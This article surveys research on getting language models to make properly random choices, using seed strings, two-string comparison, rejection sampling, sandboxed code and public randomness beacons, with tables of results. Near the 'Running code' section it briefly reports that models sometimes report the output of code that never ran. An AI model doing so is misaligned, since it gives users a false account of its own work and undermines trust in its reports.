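Suppose the string is `k3T9`, and heads should come up 30% of the time. Computers store these characters as the numbers 107, 51, 84 and 57, which add up to 299. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 9. If 0, 1 and 2 stand for heads and the other remainders for tails, the answer is tails. The prompt does not specify the arithmetic, and the model that Misaki and Akiba studied most closely usually added up the characters like this for even choices. For uneven choices, it often used a rolling hash, which multiplies each character's number by a different power of a fixed base before adding.

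Misaki and Akiba tested this 30/70 choice on five models, with ten sets of 100 calls each. They measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match. Multiplied by 1,000, the results were:

| Model | Ordinary request | With a seed string |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 |
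| o4-mini-high | 86.1 | 13.1 |
| Ordinary pseudo-random generator | 1.9 | – |

GPT-4o scored 117.3 when asked in the ordinary way, the same as a model that always answers tails, so it never answered heads. With a seed string it scored 9.6, which corresponds to a typical error of about 13 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.5, which corresponds to an error of about 5 points, no more than chance would produce in 100 fair draws.

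The method also worked in rock-paper-scissors against programs designed to exploit patterns. Misaki and Akiba matched a model against ten of these programs, all of which could see every earlier move. The model roughly broke even over matches of 100 games when it used seed strings, but lost consistently when it could choose freely.

Adding up the characters' numbers helps because their biases partly cancel out. Suppose each character's number is odd 70% of the time, and the answer depends on whether the total is odd or even. One character gives a 70/30 split. Two independent characters give an even total with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, and eight give 50.03%.

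This calculation assumes that the characters vary independently, but models tend to repeat whole strings. Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its seeds with `K7mP9xQ2`, according to *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, the August 2026 study that found biased characters in such strings. The arithmetic cannot correct this, because a fixed calculation adds no randomness. In Irregular's test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same password 36% of the time. If a model repeated a seed that often and always used the same arithmetic, one option would win at least 36% of the draws, which is 14 times a fair share in a draw among 40 people.

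Misaki and Akiba also had a model write strings at temperature zero, and found that longer reasoning made the strings harder to compress. They took this as evidence of high entropy. But if the model runs identically each time at temperature zero, it writes the same strings, so anyone who can repeat the run can predict them.

### Comparing two strings

The August 2026 study proposes a correction that uses two strings of 16 characters. The model shuffles each string, then compares them position by position. It writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher number and 0 otherwise. With strings of only four characters, `k3T9` and `Qz7b`, the comparisons are:

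| First string | Second string | Bit |
|---|---|---|
| k (107) | Q (81) | 1 |
| 3 (51) | z (122) | 0 |
| T (84) | 7 (55) | 1 |
| 9 (57) | b (98) | 0 |

The bits 1010 are 10 in binary, and 10/16 = 0.625 is the random number. A model that overuses certain characters overuses them in both strings, so neither string should usually have the higher character. If the two characters are independent and match with probability γ, the chance of a 1 is

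(1 − γ) / 2

With 95 equally likely characters, the chance of getting a 1 is 49.5%. If one pair in ten matched, it would be 45%. Von Neumann's correction for a biased coin is similar, but it discards matching pairs instead of counting them as 0.

The researchers asked five models for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D on sets of 200 numbers, for which a fair source stays below 0.096 about 95% of the time:

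| Model | Ordinary request | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.303 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.268 | 0.184 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.089 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single-string method, because Misaki and Akiba designed it for choosing among options, not for producing decimals. But two strings also worked better for choosing where to put a quiz's correct answer. Qwen3.5-9B put the answer at C 64% of the time with an ordinary request, 38% with one string and 25% with two.

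The models made many arithmetic mistakes. MiniMax-M2.5 compared all 16 characters correctly in fewer than a quarter of its attempts. But these mistakes usually had little effect on the overall distribution. Most of the remaining error came from the strings, which are not truly independent because the model writes the second after seeing the first.

To measure this, the researchers replaced the model's strings with ones from the operating system's generator and had a program do the arithmetic. This gave the lowest D in every case they tested. For Claude Opus 4.6, D fell from 0.137 to 0.055 on the even spread. Misaki and Akiba had found that outside strings did slightly worse than the model's own on uneven choices. But in their test the model still had to do the arithmetic, and they suspected that its own strings were easier for it to work with.

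*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* warns against using the method for secret keys or decisions with direct financial stakes, because an opponent who knows enough about the prompt and the system could predict the strings.

### Accepting or rejecting a proposed value

Xiao and colleagues let a program supply part of the randomness. In verbalized rejection sampling, a program proposes a fair random bit and the model decides whether to accept it. If the model rejects the bit, the program proposes another. Suppose 1 should come up 75% of the time. The model should accept every 1 and a third of the 0s. Half of all proposals are then accepted 1s, and one sixth are accepted 0s, so 1s make up

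(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 75%

of the accepted values.

When the program proposes a 0, the model still has to choose at random whether to accept it, and models make such choices badly. But its errors matter less here. If it accepted 53% of the 0s instead of 33%, the share of 1s would be 65% instead of 75%, so an error of 20 percentage points in the model's choices would cause an error of only 10 in the result. For a fair coin, the model should accept every proposal, so all the randomness comes from the program.

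The average error for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.20 to 0.06 over the same 101 probabilities and four wordings. GPT-4.1-nano improved less, from 0.21 to 0.11. A perfect source would score about 0.03, since the researchers collected only 100 values for each probability. Part of the improvement came from the new prompt. Llama's error fell to 0.12 even when the program always proposed a 1, which removed the outside randomness. Teaching the model the correct formula for the acceptance probability made the full method slightly worse.

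The method needs up to twice as many calls on average. A program that can toss a fair coin can also make a 75/25 choice directly, so the model isn't needed for the choice when someone can write that program. Xiao and colleagues agree that an ordinary sampler is better where one is available. They intend the method for systems that cannot run code and for studying what models can do by themselves.

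### Converting a number from outside

The model has less to do if it receives a random number and only has to convert it. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 (to three places) and asked for an even choice among red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black. The calculation is

0.639 × 7 = 4.47, rounded down to 4

Counting from 0, option 4 is the fifth colour, purple, which is what the model answered.

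Small models could not do this reliably. Gu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 on converting such numbers into digits from 0 to 9 and into values from a bell curve. These are the p-values, where a very small one means that the results did not fit:

| Parameters | Digits 0 to 9 | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | about 10⁻²³² |
| 1.7 billion | 0.0002 | about 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
| 4 billion | 0.23 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
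| 8 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 billion | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 billion | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The four larger models have the same p-value for digits, as they would if they had all converted the same numbers correctly. A bell curve requires harder arithmetic, and the 4-billion-parameter model failed at it.

Models can also work through a pseudo-random generator's steps in writing if the prompt contains the generator's code and a seed. Qwen3-8B gave the correct digit 97.5% of the time, but Qwen3-1.7B did so only 21% of the time. This method takes a lot of text to produce one digit, and each call needs a new seed from outside the model. When Gu and colleagues let the models choose the seed, the models picked some seeds more often than others, and the output was biased again.

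A program can instead randomise the prompt. To simulate survey respondents, Jang and colleagues chose at random among 36 versions of each prompt, with reordered options and rephrased questions. This reduced the distance between GPT-4o's answers and the Pew results from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls. Shuffling helps most when a model is biased towards a position in the list rather than a particular option. Misaki and Akiba found that 50 rewordings with shuffled options worked well when the options were meant to be equally likely, but worse when they were not.

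### Running code

Many models can write and run a program to make a random choice, which should work but doesn't always. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python in a sandbox, an isolated environment that starts afresh for each call. The models called Python's standard function for random whole numbers, but their answers kept repeating the same few values. Python normally chooses an unpredictable seed when it starts, so the researchers suspect that something in the sandbox fixed the seed.

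The researchers then told the models to seed the generator themselves, for example with the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did so consistently, and its draws passed as fair. Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the line that sets the seed, and their results remained biased to varying degrees. Calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers. The clock is also a poor seed for anything secret, as the flaw in Netscape's browser showed.

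Gu and colleagues suggest giving the model a stateful sampler, a tool that remembers its generator's state between calls. Each call then uses the next number in the sequence, even in a fresh sandbox. For most purposes, the operating system's cryptographic generator is simpler. It keeps its state outside the Python program and mixes in fresh entropy, so a seed fixed inside Python has no effect on it. Python's `secrets.randbelow(7)` uses this generator to return a number from 0 to 6 without modulo bias. Copied virtual machines can still produce the same numbers unless they reseed.

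The model must also use the tool. Coding agents sometimes make up a password when they could have run a command, and a model may report the result of code that never ran. It is therefore safer if the surrounding program makes every draw and gives the model the result, so the model never has to decide when to use a tool.

### Draws that other people must trust

Even with a perfect generator, an organiser can rerun a draw in private until a friend wins. If something is at stake, entrants need a way to check that this did not happen.

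One solution is commit-and-reveal. Suppose two people want to choose fairly among 40 options. Each secretly picks a number from 0 to 39, adds a long random string, and publishes a hash of the two together. The hash commits them to the number without revealing it. Without the string, anyone could hash all 40 numbers and see which one matched. Once both hashes are public, they reveal their numbers and strings, which anyone can check against the hashes. If the numbers are 23 and 31, the total is 54, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 40, so option 14 wins. The result is fair if at least one of them picked evenly and neither knew the other's number, so one of the two could even be a language model that always picks 17.

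Whoever reveals last already knows the result and can refuse to reveal an unwelcome number. The rules need to specify in advance what happens if someone refuses, for instance that they lose.

A public randomness beacon avoids this for large groups. It publishes new random numbers on a schedule, with a digital signature and a permanent record. NIST runs one that publishes 512 bits every minute. The organiser announces which future value will decide the draw, and anybody can repeat the calculation afterwards.

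Suppose a school has 40 applicants for three places and uses a language model to handle the applications:

1. The model reads the applications and lists the applicants. A member of staff checks the list and numbers it from 0 to 39.
2. On Monday, the school publishes the numbered list, the rule for the draw, and the beacon value it will use, the one due at noon on Friday. It can identify applicants by code to protect their privacy.
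3. After noon on Friday, an ordinary program reads the beacon's bits eight at a time, which gives numbers from 0 to 255. It ignores numbers from 240 up, which would cause modulo bias, and divides the others by 40. The remainder is the winner's number. If that person has already won, the program moves on.

If the beacon's first five numbers were 157, 243, 12, 197 and 178, the draw would go like this:

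| Beacon number | Remainder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 157 | 37 | Applicant 37 wins |
| 243 | – | Ignored because it is 240 or more |
| 12 | 12 | Applicant 12 wins |
| 197 | 37 | Ignored because applicant 37 has already won |
| 178 | 18 | Applicant 18 wins |

Each applicant has a 3 in 40 chance, and all 9,880 possible groups of three are equally likely. The model doesn't choose the applicants, so its bias toward certain numbers doesn't affect the result. It could still make the draw unfair by leaving someone off the list or by listing someone twice, which would nearly double that person's chance. Publishing the list on Monday gives applicants time to notice these errors.

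The school must also trust the beacon's operator not to choose a convenient value. To reduce this risk, the school can publish the hash of a secret random number on Monday, reveal the number after the beacon's value appears, and use a hash of both for the draw. Neither the school nor the operator can then predict the winners without the other's number. The school could still refuse to reveal its number, so the rules should include a fallback.

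### Training for even choices

These methods all leave the network's biased probabilities as they are. Jang and colleagues think a lasting fix belongs in training, and suggest three changes:

- penalise the model when its probabilities differ from those in the request;
- reward groups of answers instead of single ones;
- test models by repeating the same call many times.

Gu and colleagues tested none of these. They point to earlier work in which small networks learned to use a random seed, but expect this to be difficult for current language models.

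Other researchers have trained models for variety, which is an easier goal because it doesn't require each answer to have an exact probability. A model could write ten different good stories and still choose 7 far too often when asked for a random number. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model so that its user can steer it towards different correct answers. This kept its attempts more varied during later reinforcement learning on maths and programming. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, with special tokens that specify which kind of answer to give.

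No one appears to have published a measurement of how much computation it takes to train a model to draw evenly, but part of it can be estimated. A reward for evenness has to be calculated from many answers together. With 16 digits, even a fair source has a total variation distance from uniform of about 0.3 by chance, and it takes about 570 digits to bring this down to 0.05. A training program could distinguish a model that always answers 7 from a fair one with far fewer, but correcting the last few percentage points would require hundreds of answers to each prompt. For open models that answer without reasoning first, a program that reads the probabilities directly, as Ansari did, would avoid much of this sampling.

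More variety could also make a model worse at other tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that too much variety produces random, unhelpful answers, so training would have to teach the model when to vary its answers and when to give the best one.

Even a perfectly trained network would still need a sampler with the right temperature and an unpredictable seed.
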